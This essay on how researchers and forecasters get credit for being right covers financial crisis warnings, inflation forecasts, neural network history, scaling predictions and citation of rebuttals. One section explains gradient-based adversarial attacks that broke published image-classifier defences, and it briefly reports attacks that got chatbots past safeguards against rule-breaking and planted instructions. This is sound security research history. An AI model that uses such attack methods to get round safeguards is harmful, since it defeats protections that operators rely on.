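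False alarms, meaning predictions of a crash that did not come, quickly distinguish careful forecasters from reckless ones. Suppose careful forecasters raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of quiet periods and reckless ones do so in 60 per cent.

| Forecasters | Reckless | Careful | Reckless share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Right about one crash | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Right about two crashes | 3.6 | 0.9 | 80% |
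| Right about one crash, with no false alarm in five quiet periods | 0.06 | 8.6 | under 1% |

We therefore learn far more about these forecasters from five quiet periods than from a second crash. The careful forecaster's warnings are also more useful. If a crash comes in one period out of 20, a careful forecaster's warning is right about 34 per cent of the time, while a reckless forecaster's is right only 5 per cent of the time, which is no more often than crashes happen anyway.

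Forecasters benefit from advertising their successes, but few people have a reason to keep track of a stranger's failures. The economist Steven Levitt told Freakonomics that his mother, a self-proclaimed psychic, predicted a stock market crash every year. She was right twice in 15 years and talked about those two predictions a lot, and Levitt had to remind her of the other 13.

Critics can also make too much of false alarms, because a fair count has to include the recessions that forecasters missed. In a 1966 column that Scientific American cites, the economist Paul Samuelson joked that Wall Street had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Taken literally, that is an excellent record, since the market would have predicted all five recessions with only four false alarms. Professional forecasters often predict none. According to the economist Dean Baker, none of the 50 forecasters in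 the Blue Chip survey in the autumn of 2000 predicted the following year's recession.

The general mistake is choosing which forecasts to examine based on what happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports a simulation of 10,000 outcomes that compared the best possible forecast with one that was always 2.5 standard deviations higher. Over all outcomes, the best forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the exaggerated one 2.51. Over only the highest 5 per cent of outcomes, the exaggerated forecast did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters who expect to be checked only after a crisis have an incentive to overstate the chance of one. The problem persists in weather research, where *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) criticises comparisons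 of AI models that use only the occasions when extreme weather occurred.

A prize for vindicated objectors would select people by outcome. Fang warns in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that such awards could go to "a procession of cranks". The remedy is to sort by forecast instead. A committee could collect every forecast that gave a 10 per cent chance of a crisis and check whether a crisis followed about one time in ten.

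Newspapers usually judge forecasters by outcome. A 2011 headline in Lerch and colleagues' collection calls the bank analyst Meredith Whitney a seer. She had become famous in 2007 for foreseeing trouble at Citigroup. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American local governments within a year, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Defaults in 2011 came to a small fraction of that.

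### Why most forecasters stay with the crowd

Many forecasters say the same thing, which is odd if boldness is so well rewarded. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) explains how managers who care about their reputations may ignore what they know and copy other managers, because being wrong hurts their reputations less when others are wrong too.

In one economic model, two managers decide in turn whether to make the same kind of investment. Each is either able or not, and neither knows which. Observers judge them by what they chose and how the investment turned out. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Less able managers see only noise. When the two managers disagree, observers therefore suspect that at least one of them is less able.

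Some invented numbers show how this works for forecasters. Suppose half of them are able and two outcomes are equally likely. All the able forecasters see the same evidence, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time, and the others might as well toss a coin. If observers assume that everyone says what they think, these are the chances they will give that the second forecaster is able:

| Second forecaster | Agreed with the first | Disagreed with the first |
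| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

A forecaster who starts with a reputation of 50 per cent loses very little of it by being wrong along with others, but almost all of it by being wrong alone. Being right alone also leads to a lower reputation than being right together. A second forecaster whose evidence contradicts the first forecast should consider the two outcomes equally likely. That forecaster can then expect a reputation of 33 per cent from speaking honestly and about 56 per cent from agreeing with the first.

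Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would face this pressure to conform only if able managers made the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that this condition is usually unnecessary. Once the first manager has revealed some evidence, the second will often think the first is probably right, so agreeing is the most likely way to look right too, even if able managers' errors are independent. In a long enough line of such managers, someone will eventually start copying.

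Forecasters face both pressures, and the balance seems to depend on who they are. Levitt says pension fund managers want to stay in the middle of the pack, where nobody can blame them much if things go wrong. Older and more established economists often stray further from the consensus, according to research by Owen Lamont described in Houck's *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*. Denrell chose the *Wall Street Journal* data because he thought its forecasters, unlike television pundits, had no incentive to exaggerate. But Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, studied the same panel because other research suggested that professional forecasters might have such an incentive.

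A forecaster can also disagree with the crowd because the crowd is overreacting. *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) used surveys from 89 countries going back to 1989 and found that average forecasts were too extreme at every horizon. The average forecasts overreacted to news at horizons of two years or more and underreacted at horizons of a year or less. A moderate forecast can therefore go against the consensus, though it will rarely bring the forecaster much recognition.

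A lone warning is hard to interpret without knowing what the person stood to lose. A young analyst who breaks with the consensus at some risk to her job probably has strong evidence. The same warning from a commentator whose audience likes alarm is much weaker evidence of good judgement, even if it comes true.

### Rajan at Jackson Hole

*Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* (Rajan, 2005) argued that new kinds of finance could leave economies more exposed to turmoil than before. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had a good deal to lose when he spoke at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, on 27 August 2005. The world's leading central bankers had gathered to honour Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as chairman of the Federal Reserve.

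Rajan accepted that finance had made the world much better off overall by spreading risk and giving more people access to money, but he worried about investment managers' incentives. They gained more from high returns than they suffered from low ones. They could improve their apparent performance by taking risks that rarely materialised and that their investors couldn't see, such as selling insurance against disasters. For example, a fund that earned an extra 2 per cent in 19 years out of 20 and lost 50 per cent in the other would lose an average of 0.6 per cent a year. Until the large loss came, though, its manager would look talented and anyone who criticised the fund would look foolish. Managers also had reason to buy what their rivals were buying, to avoid falling behind them. Rajan thanked several economists for comments on a draft, including Jeremy Stein, who had helped develop the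 herding model.

Rajan said that if many of these rare risks materialised at once, banks might not know which other banks had suffered the losses and might stop lending to one another. He described the chance of a catastrophic meltdown as greater than before but still small, and he gave no date.

The Federal Reserve governor Donald Kohn, who had also commented on the draft, gave the formal reply. He called the paper interesting and stimulating. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the "Greenspan doctrine", a belief in private interest and technological change as forces for economic good. He thought new ways of spreading risk had made banks more robust. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, found Rajan's premise slightly Luddite and largely misguided. Rajan later compared himself to an early Christian at a convention of half-starved lions,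 though the economist Alan Blinder had defended him.

Much of what Rajan described happened. The insurer AIG had sold protection on enormous quantities of mortgage securities and needed a government rescue in September 2008. Banks became afraid to lend to each other because they didn't know who held the losses. His account of the cause has held up less clearly. In 2011 Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had more of their own wealth at stake did no better in the crisis, and that many of those executives lost large sums. This counts against the simple story that bankers knowingly gambled with other people's money. It is weaker evidence about the traders and fund managers Rajan mainly had in mind.

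Rajan received plenty of credit. In January 2009, *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, a blog post that reused his paper's title, cited him against the claim that nobody had seen the crisis coming. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 757 citations to his paper. His 2010 book on the crisis won a major prize, and he later ran India's central bank. *The Fundamental Problems Of The Financial Crisis Are Still With Us*, an interview he gave Finanz und Wirtschaft after leaving the bank, still opens with the scene at Jackson Hole. But he was already eminent in 2005, so his career can't show whether a junior economist would have benefited as much from the same paper.

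Rajan's warning is also hard to attribute to luck, because he described a weakness and explained how it could cause a crash rather than predicting one. His audience could have examined that explanation in 2005, whether or not a crisis ever came. One correct warning is better evidence of judgement when it comes with reasoning that others can examine in this way.

### Who saw the crisis coming?

In June 2009 the Dutch economist Dirk Bezemer tried to replace anecdotes with a systematic search. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, looked for people who had publicly predicted the crisis and asked what they had in common. To qualify, a person had to meet four conditions:

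- They had explained how they reached their conclusion.
- They had predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and had connected the two.
- They had made the prediction themselves, in public.
- They had attached some timing to it.

Twelve people qualified, including Dean Baker, Nouriel Roubini, Robert Shiller and Wynne Godley. Bezemer argued that many of them thought in terms of accounting, or the flow of funds. They tracked who owed what to whom, so they noticed when households' spending depended on ever more debt. The models that central banks and most academic economists used largely left out debt and gave no warning.

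Bezemer's conditions are much stricter than those behind most lists of vindicated outsiders. They exclude people who only spoke vaguely of a bubble and people who claimed foresight only afterwards. They also exclude Rajan, at least on timing. Some of the remaining predictions are impressively specific. According to Levy Economics Institute's *Why some economists could see the crisis coming*, the institute where Godley worked predicted in April 2007 that US growth would slow "almost to zero sometime between now and 2008". The economy barely grew in 2008 and shrank the year after.

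But Bezemer applied the conditions after the event, and only to people who had predicted it correctly. The conditions don't limit how many earlier crises a person may have wrongly predicted, so a reckless forecaster could meet all four by publishing a new explanation and a new date every year. After 2009, Peter Schiff, who was also on the list, warned of runaway inflation, but inflation stayed low for a decade.

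The case for accounting models is also weaker unless we know how many economists who used them missed the crisis, and how many used them to predict crises in other years. The people on Bezemer's list held very different theories. Fred Harrison's 2005 prediction that the property market would turn at the end of 2007 or early in 2008 was remarkably accurate, but he derived the date from a supposed 18-year cycle in land prices. Godley's reasoning had nothing to do with such a cycle, so the two can't have understood the cause equally well.

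Somebody could repeat the study with much less hindsight by collecting every prediction of a crisis published in, say, 2000 to 2006 and applying Bezemer's conditions to all of them. They could then compare the successes and false alarms of people who used accounting models with everyone else's. This would take far more reading than listing only the people who were right, which may be why such lists are so common.

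### Summers on inflation

Summers, who had dismissed Rajan's warning in 2005, gave a famous warning of his own in February 2021. The month before, President-elect Joe Biden had proposed spending $1.9 trillion on pandemic relief. Summers wrote in *The Washington Post* that the new spending would come to around $150 billion a month, while the gap between what the US economy was producing and what it could produce was about $50 billion a month and shrinking. He thought so much extra demand might cause inflation of a kind Americans had not seen in a generation.

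Lawrence Summers supported his warning about inflation with arithmetic that anyone could check, but many economists who shared his politics disagreed. Inflation then rose to 9.1 per cent in June 2022, the highest in 40 years. Paul Krugman, who had disagreed with Summers, wrote in a column the next month that he had been wrong. In March 2021 Summers had also given one-in-three odds to each of three outcomes, which were stagflation (high inflation with weak growth), a recession after the Federal Reserve tightened policy sharply, and fast growth without inflation. What followed was high inflation with strong growth and employment, which doesn't closely match any of the three. His public reputation rests on the warning, and few people remember the probabilities.

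In June 2022 Summers said in London that the United States would need five years of unemployment above 5 per cent to bring inflation down. He gave three equivalents: one year at 10 per cent, two years at 7.5 or five years at 6. Each adds up to five percentage points of unemployment above 5 per cent, summed over the years. Inflation fell to 3 per cent within a year. Unemployment was 3.6 per cent at the start and end of that year and stayed below 5 per cent through 2024, so the total was zero instead of five. Inflation had not quite returned to the Federal Reserve's 2 per cent target, but Summers was badly wrong about how much unemployment it would take to reduce it.

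A reader who doubled their trust in Summers after 2021 would have been misled in 2022. His case differs slightly from that of Denrell and Fang's overreacting forecasters, because he did not habitually predict inflation every year. He seems to have applied the same idea both times, that an overheated economy causes inflation and only a slack one cures it.

His second forecast therefore helps show whether he was right about the first for the right reasons. Scott Sumner, in Econlib's *Unconditional prediction is overrated*, argues that a correct prediction earns much more credit if the cause that the forecaster named also operated. He compares a forecast based on false premises to calling heads because God enjoys looking at George Washington. If excess demand had caused most of the inflation, one might expect that bringing it down would be painful. Inflation fell quickly and painlessly, which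 suggests that much of it came from temporary supply chain problems and high energy prices. In 2023, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard likewise attributed most of the early surge to energy prices, food prices and shortages of goods such as cars. They found that the tight labour market mattered little at first but more as time went on. Blanchard had no motive to belittle the warning, since he had made much the same one in 2021. Inflation in the euro area also went above 10 per cent, with much less government stimulus, though Europe suffered far more from the loss of Russian gas.

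Summers's defenders also have evidence. In 2022 Òscar Jordà and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries and estimated that its pandemic support had added about three percentage points to inflation by the end of 2021. Inflation was then about 7 per cent, so by that estimate Summers was partly right about the cause. But supply shocks he had not predicted also raised inflation, which made his forecast look better than it was.

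Demand could also have caused much of the inflation and still been easier to reduce than Summers thought. In July 2022 he, Blanchard and Alex Domash argued that job vacancies, which were at a record high, had never fallen far without a large rise in unemployment. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, and Andrew Figura replied the same month that this time employers could withdraw vacancies without dismissing many people, and that unemployment might rise by only about one percentage point. Vacancies then fell from about 12 million to about 8 million by mid-2024, while unemployment rose by roughly half a point. Waller and Figura had described the mechanism and the approximate size of the effect beforehand, but they are much less famous for it than Summers is for his 2021 warning.

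## Machine learning: what happened to abandoned ideas and to published criticism?

Waller and Figura's forecast came true within two years, but the researchers who kept working on neural networks after most of their field had dropped them waited decades to be proved right. A neural network is a program, made of many simple connected units, that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Nearly all leading AI systems are now neural networks, but few American AI researchers worked on them in the 1970s.

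### What Minsky and Papert proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the best-known early network, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. His Mark 1 machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, which fed 512 intermediate units through fixed connections. Those units fed eight output units through connections with adjustable weights. An output unit fired if its weighted signals added up to more than a threshold. Whenever the machine gave a wrong answer, a simple rule changed the weights. Rosenblatt claimed that if any set of weights could solve a problem, this rule would find one in a finite number of steps. Marvin Minsky, who had been at school with him and had tried neural networks himself, didn't believe this at first. Rosenblatt was right, so Minsky began to ask what such a machine could not do.

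The simplest limitation appears with two inputs. No choice of weights can make an output unit fire when exactly one input is on and stay silent otherwise. When both inputs are off, the total is zero, so the threshold must be zero or higher to keep the unit silent. For the unit to fire when either input is on alone, each input's weight must exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights exceeds it as well, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

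Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent several years proving results of this kind about larger machines, and published them in 1969 as *Perceptrons*. They assumed that each intermediate unit takes input from only a small part of the image, since a unit that covers the whole image isn't combining local evidence. They showed that a perceptron can't determine whether the number of dark squares in an image is odd or even unless at least one unit covers the whole image. It also can't determine whether a figure is all in one piece if its units cover only small patches. For example, a change at either end of a broken figure might join it up, while changes at both ends would leave it in two pieces. If no unit covers both ends, the effects of the two changes add up. For the perceptron to classify the joined figures correctly, each change alone must push the total above the threshold. Both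 together then push it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the broken figure as a single piece.

### From one layer to the whole field

Perceptron researchers already knew a way round these limits. In the two-input case, they could add a unit that fires only when both inputs are on and then subtracts two from the total. But they lacked a rule for training a network with more than one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert had proved nothing about whether such a rule existed. They offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending their subject to more layers would be "sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem. Many readers nevertheless took the book as proof that all neural networks were a dead end. According to the pattern-recognition blog 37steps, people who presented work on multilayer networks in that field were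 asked "didn't you read Minsky and Papert?" for almost 25 years.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the participants in 1989 to find out how this happened. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) reports that the field was in trouble well before the book came out. A group at the Stanford Research Institute had moved into robotics when its money ran out in 1966. Bernard Widrow's group had failed to train multilayer networks and was applying its methods, with more success, to antennas and telephone systems. Widrow thought the theorems were good mathematics but irrelevant to the more complicated networks he had studied, though by then he had no reason to return to the field and say so.

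David Block, a colleague in Rosenblatt's group, replied to Minsky and Papert in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. He also complained that they had treated the single-layer machine as final, when its builders saw it as a first step. Both points were fair, but Block could not say how to train a machine with more layers.

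Funding also mattered. Rosenblatt depended on the Office of Naval Research, whose grants were around $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI, the rival approach based on explicit rules. Minsky and Papert admitted that they had wanted to stop funding for perceptrons. Papert later retold the story as a fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, where he and Minsky are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White (perceptrons) so that her sister (symbolic AI) can keep ARPA's money.

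Olazaran concludes that the critics won because they had stronger allies, not because their case was inherently better than the reply. That is hard to accept for the theorems, which are true regardless of who had funding. His own evidence also shows a real technical obstacle, since three groups had tried to train multilayer networks and failed. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt while at the Navy, doubted that a larger machine would have achieved anything with the electronics of the time. Olazaran is much more convincing about the guess that multilayer networks were hopeless, because the field acted as if there were evidence for it when there was none.

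The critics' accounts changed as the field's opinion did. *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) describes this as a rewriting of the official history. In 1981 Minsky told a journalist that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that the book had stopped them. In 1988, when neural networks were back in fashion, Papert stressed that more than half of the book was favourable to perceptrons.

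Minsky and Papert were early objectors who were right about the single-layer perceptron and wrong about its multilayer successors. They kept their proof about the first separate from their guess about the second, as a good referee would ask, but the field gave them full credit for both. A conference track for refutations would have accepted their theorems, and should have.

### Who kept going, and what brought the idea back

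Rosenblatt worked on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971. His last one, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak. Others who continued in the 1970s included Teuvo Kohonen, Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, and Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan. Many of them moved closer to neuroscience and psychology, where colleagues were less committed to symbolic AI. Barry Marshall did something similar when he took his work on stomach bacteria to microbiologists.

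The missing training rule became famous in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published experiments with backpropagation. Backpropagation works backwards through a network's layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It needs units whose output changes smoothly, unlike Rosenblatt's, which were either on or off. Interest in neural networks revived for several years, then faded again. By the late 1990s most machine learning researchers preferred methods that had cleaner theory and did better on the small datasets of the day. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began funding a small programme under Hinton, which helped the remaining enthusiasts stay in touch.

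The second revival was much quicker. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within about two years, most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks. A large difference on a test they already trusted had persuaded far more people than twenty years of argument.

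The delay caused by the neglect is difficult to estimate. The winning network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs and ran for almost a week on two graphics cards, and nobody in 1975 had either. More support for the dissidents might have produced backpropagation several years sooner, but the results of 2012 would still have been impossible until the hardware existed.

### Schmidhuber's complaints

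The main prizes came late. Yoshua Bengio, Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs". In 2024, 52 years after starting his doctorate, Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who spent most of his career in Switzerland, has argued for years that such awards go to the wrong people. He published a critique in 2015 after Bengio, Hinton and LeCun reviewed the field in *Nature*, objected again to the Turing Award, and called the physics prize a Nobel Prize for plagiarism. His case rests on dates:

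- Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965, four years before Minsky and Papert guessed that such work would be sterile.
- Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method behind backpropagation in 1970, though he did not apply it to neural networks.
- Amari described a network much like Hopfield's in 1972, ten years before Hopfield.
- Fukushima designed the layered image-recognition network that LeCun's later resembled, and published it in 1979.

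Hinton answered in 2020 that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said others had invented it earlier, and that his contribution was to show clearly that it could make networks learn useful internal representations. LeCun told *The New York Times* in 2016 that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and claimed credit he didn't deserve.

Schmidhuber is largely right about the dates, but Hinton has a good answer on backpropagation. Linnainmaa had found an efficient way to calculate derivatives, but this didn't show that a network trained with them would learn anything worthwhile, and many people expected it to get stuck on poor solutions. Showing that such networks could learn well was a separate discovery. The priority rule doesn't determine which discovery should count, and the prize committees mostly chose the second.

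Researchers who make an idea work do not always get the credit for it. In 2011 Dan Cireşan and others in Schmidhuber's group ran a network on graphics cards and won a contest to recognise traffic signs, making about half as many errors as people did. Hinton's team won its contest a year later, with a larger set of images and a much larger audience. Eminent researchers at well-known universities received most of the later credit, which fits a pattern Robert Merton described.

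Some of the people on Schmidhuber's list have since won major awards. Fukushima received the Franklin Institute's Bower Award in 2021 and Amari the Kyoto Prize in 2025. Ivakhnenko died in 2007, and Rosenblatt had been dead for more than thirty years when an engineering society named an award after him. A young researcher choosing a topic in 1970 could not reasonably have counted on such recognition.

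### Early belief in scaling

Once neural networks worked, people disagreed about how capable they could become. Some thought developers could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, mainly by training simple networks on more data with more computing power. Sutskever told a conference in 2014 that a very big network with enough data was certain to succeed. The reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods that exploit computing power had always beaten clever designs in the long run.

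*What just happened?* gives Ngo's insider account of who believed this. Dario Amodei wrote a long document about the "big blob of compute" around 2018 but never released it. In 2019 Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic, apart from Shane Legg, one of its founders.

The doubters at DeepMind included some of the field's most successful researchers. Many of them thought an AI would have to learn by acting in some kind of world. One team was building a huge virtual world called Gaia, where artificial creatures would hunt and eat each other. Ngo doesn't think anything came of it. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, thought language was too detached from the real world to teach a machine much. After Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI, he replied that the people who wrote the text had lived in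 that world, so the text already contained much of what they knew.

Some public evidence favoured the believers in scaling. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that errors fell predictably as networks got more data. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws paper, each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error in predicting text by about 11 per cent. Readers could check whether this trend continued, but nobody could tell from it what a model with a lower error would be able to do, which was the main point in dispute. The psychologist Gary Marcus was still arguing in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Models improved greatly after that, though developers also changed how they trained them, for example by rewarding models for solving problems step by step.

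Ngo calls the early believers "directionally correct", because AI advanced faster than almost anyone expected, and "literally wrong", because Amodei and Leike thought AGI would have arrived by now. A badly chosen question would give them no credit for being directionally correct. Suppose a believer in 2019 put 90 per cent on AGI by the end of 2025 and a doubter put 10 per cent on it. If AGI had not arrived by then, the believer would score −3.3 bits and the doubter −0.15. In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median machine learning researcher gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2061. If that happens in 2028, Leike's forecast will have been about three years too early and the survey's median forecast 33 years too late. Asking each forecaster about several dates, such as 2025, 2035 and 2050, would show who was closer.

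People have made confident but wrong predictions about AI for as long as the field has existed. Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In the early 1980s, Japan's government launched a ten-year, $850 million programme to build a new generation of intelligent computers, but it fell far short. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that he could simulate a human brain within ten years.

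In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. With so many predictions, a few were bound to come close. Legg has a better claim to credit than most, because he kept repeating the same forecast. In 2011 he again left it unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year and 2028 as the average. Hans Moravec also gave a reason that people could track over time. He argued in 1988 that lack of computing power was holding AI back, and that a $1,000 machine would match the brain's computing power by about 2030. Amodei deserves much less credit for his private document, since outsiders can't see what it predicted or what else he expected.

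### Breaking defences

Neural networks also turned out to be easy to fool. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model misclassifies it. To make one from an image, an attacker calculates the gradient, which is how much the model's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The attacker then shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the error, and repeats the process.

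In January 2018, the ICLR conference accepted a batch of defences against images altered to fool a classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no mathematical guarantee. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless, which stopped the standard attacks without making the model robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partly, using changes no larger than each defence's inventors had said it could resist. Under attack, four of the seven models classified no images correctly, two classified 5 and 9 per cent correctly, and the last 55 per cent.

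One of their methods works against defences that first clean the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Since a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step as normal but calculate the gradient as if it did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many repetitions. Against defences that alter images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations.

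The paper appeared in February, before the conference met, and in July it won a best paper award at ICML. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the paper's three types of useless gradient as standard definitions. Hardly any of the critics in the earlier sections received so much credit so soon.

Athalye and colleagues also credited a defence that held up, so readers learned which approach to pursue as well as which to drop. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a network on adversarial examples, and it still classified 47 per cent of altered images correctly under the new attacks. Athalye and colleagues reported that they could not invalidate the defence's claims, and praised Madry's group for running all the right checks.

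Weak defences kept appearing, however. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more, mostly from leading conferences, even though the inventors of these defences knew about the earlier failures and had tried to design attacks against their own work. The same year Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined several attacks into an automatic test and ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one were less robust than reported, often by more than ten percentage points. In 2024 Carlini found that correcting one line of code in the tests for Sabre, a defence accepted at a top security conference, reduced its accuracy under attack to zero. The inventors repaired it, and Carlini broke the repaired version by changing one more line.

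The problem has since spread to language models. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences meant to stop people from tricking chatbots into breaking their rules or following planted instructions. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

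Criticism in this field has shortened the life of individual errors to months or even days, but after seven years of it, people were still making the same kind of error. Incentives help explain why. Researchers who invent a defence get a publication immediately and lose little if somebody breaks it a year later. Athalye and colleagues also noted that the attacker has the easier task, because one successful attack refutes a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack can succeed.

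Critics of adversarial defences have two advantages that most critics lack. First, inventors state in advance what their defence will resist, so anyone can run the code and see whether the defence fails. Many inventors also help their critics. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), another attack on published defences, thanks the inventors of those defences for sharing code and answering questions. Second, other researchers need the critics' attacks, because anyone who proposes a new defence has to test it against the best known attacks, and cites the people who devised them.

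### Rebuttals that few people read

In 2011 the fisheries scientists Jeannette Banobi, Trevor Branch and Ray Hilborn compared citations of seven prominent papers about fish stocks, all from *Nature* or *Science*, with citations of the 24 rebuttals to them. According to F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011), the seven papers had 2,982 citations in total and the rebuttals had 323. The originals received 17 times as many citations a year as the rebuttals.

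Banobi and her colleagues also looked at how later authors cited the papers. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Is Something Fishy Going On?* (2011) reports that only 5 per cent of the citations were critical and that the originals were cited just as often after the rebuttals as before. Authors who didn't cite a rebuttal accepted the original uncritically. Some authors cited a rebuttal as though it agreed with the paper it attacked, and the team had to add a category for them. Rebuttals in less famous journals did somewhat better, perhaps because they averaged about seven pages, compared with fewer than two in *Nature* and *Science*.

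This was a very small sample, and the researchers were not neutral. Hilborn had written three of the rebuttals to one of the most famous papers, in which Boris Worm and colleagues projected in 2006 that all the world's fisheries would collapse by 2048. The projection came from extending a trend line and drew at least ten rebuttals. *Citation patterns of a controversial and high-impact paper* (Branch, 2013) examined 664 papers that cited it and found that only 11 per cent mentioned 2048. Most cited it for something else, so a steady citation count doesn't show that researchers still believed the projection. Worm and Hilborn eventually met and collaborated on a 2009 study, in which they expected stocks to recover in five of ten well-studied ecosystems. Newspapers were still reporting the original projection a year later.

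Failed replications give a cleaner test, because someone has repeated the study and got a different result. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* follows 98 psychology articles from 2008 that other teams tried to replicate in a project published in 2015. Articles that failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 per cent of their citations compared with those that replicated, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 3 per cent of later articles that cited the originals also cited the replication.

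Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect with a larger sample. They tested whether citation trends for 228 papers changed after failed replications were published. Over 14 years, the original papers received an average of 14 per cent fewer citations than they otherwise would have. The loss grew with time, but the papers still kept most of their expected citations. The two results are compatible, since the first study had fewer papers and covered less time.

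Those losses are also small compared with the extra citations that doubtful findings seem to attract. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) compared 80 papers from large replication projects and found that those that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. Surprising results probably attract more attention and are more often wrong.

Published criticism fares no better in economics. In *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023) looked at replications that the *American Economic Review* had published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and citations to the original papers did not fall, even when a comment had found a serious problem. The three economists also surveyed the critics and the original authors, who often disagreed about whether the original paper's contribution still stood.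 Some later citations may therefore come from people who had read the comment and sided with the original authors.

Retraction has a much larger effect than rebuttal. *Self-correction in science* reports that it cuts a paper's citations to less than half, although retracted papers still receive about two a year. This must be partly because retracted papers have worse faults, but a retraction notice also appears on the paper itself, whereas readers have to look for a rebuttal. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* therefore recommends that journals require authors to cite replications beside the original findings, and that search engines rank the replications higher.

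## Alignment: can its disputes be settled well enough to assign credit?

A field can reward people for being right only if it can tell who was right. Many alignment claims concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the usual substitute for checking them is to trust people on distant questions based on their record on nearer ones. The largest test of this approach began in 2022.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

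The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 subject specialists and superforecasters to forecast 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave the July 2025 Olympiad gold a 2.3 per cent chance, and the specialists gave it 8.6 per cent, close to Christiano's figure in his bet with Yudkowsky. On three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent to the results AI models achieved. The specialists gave 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent.

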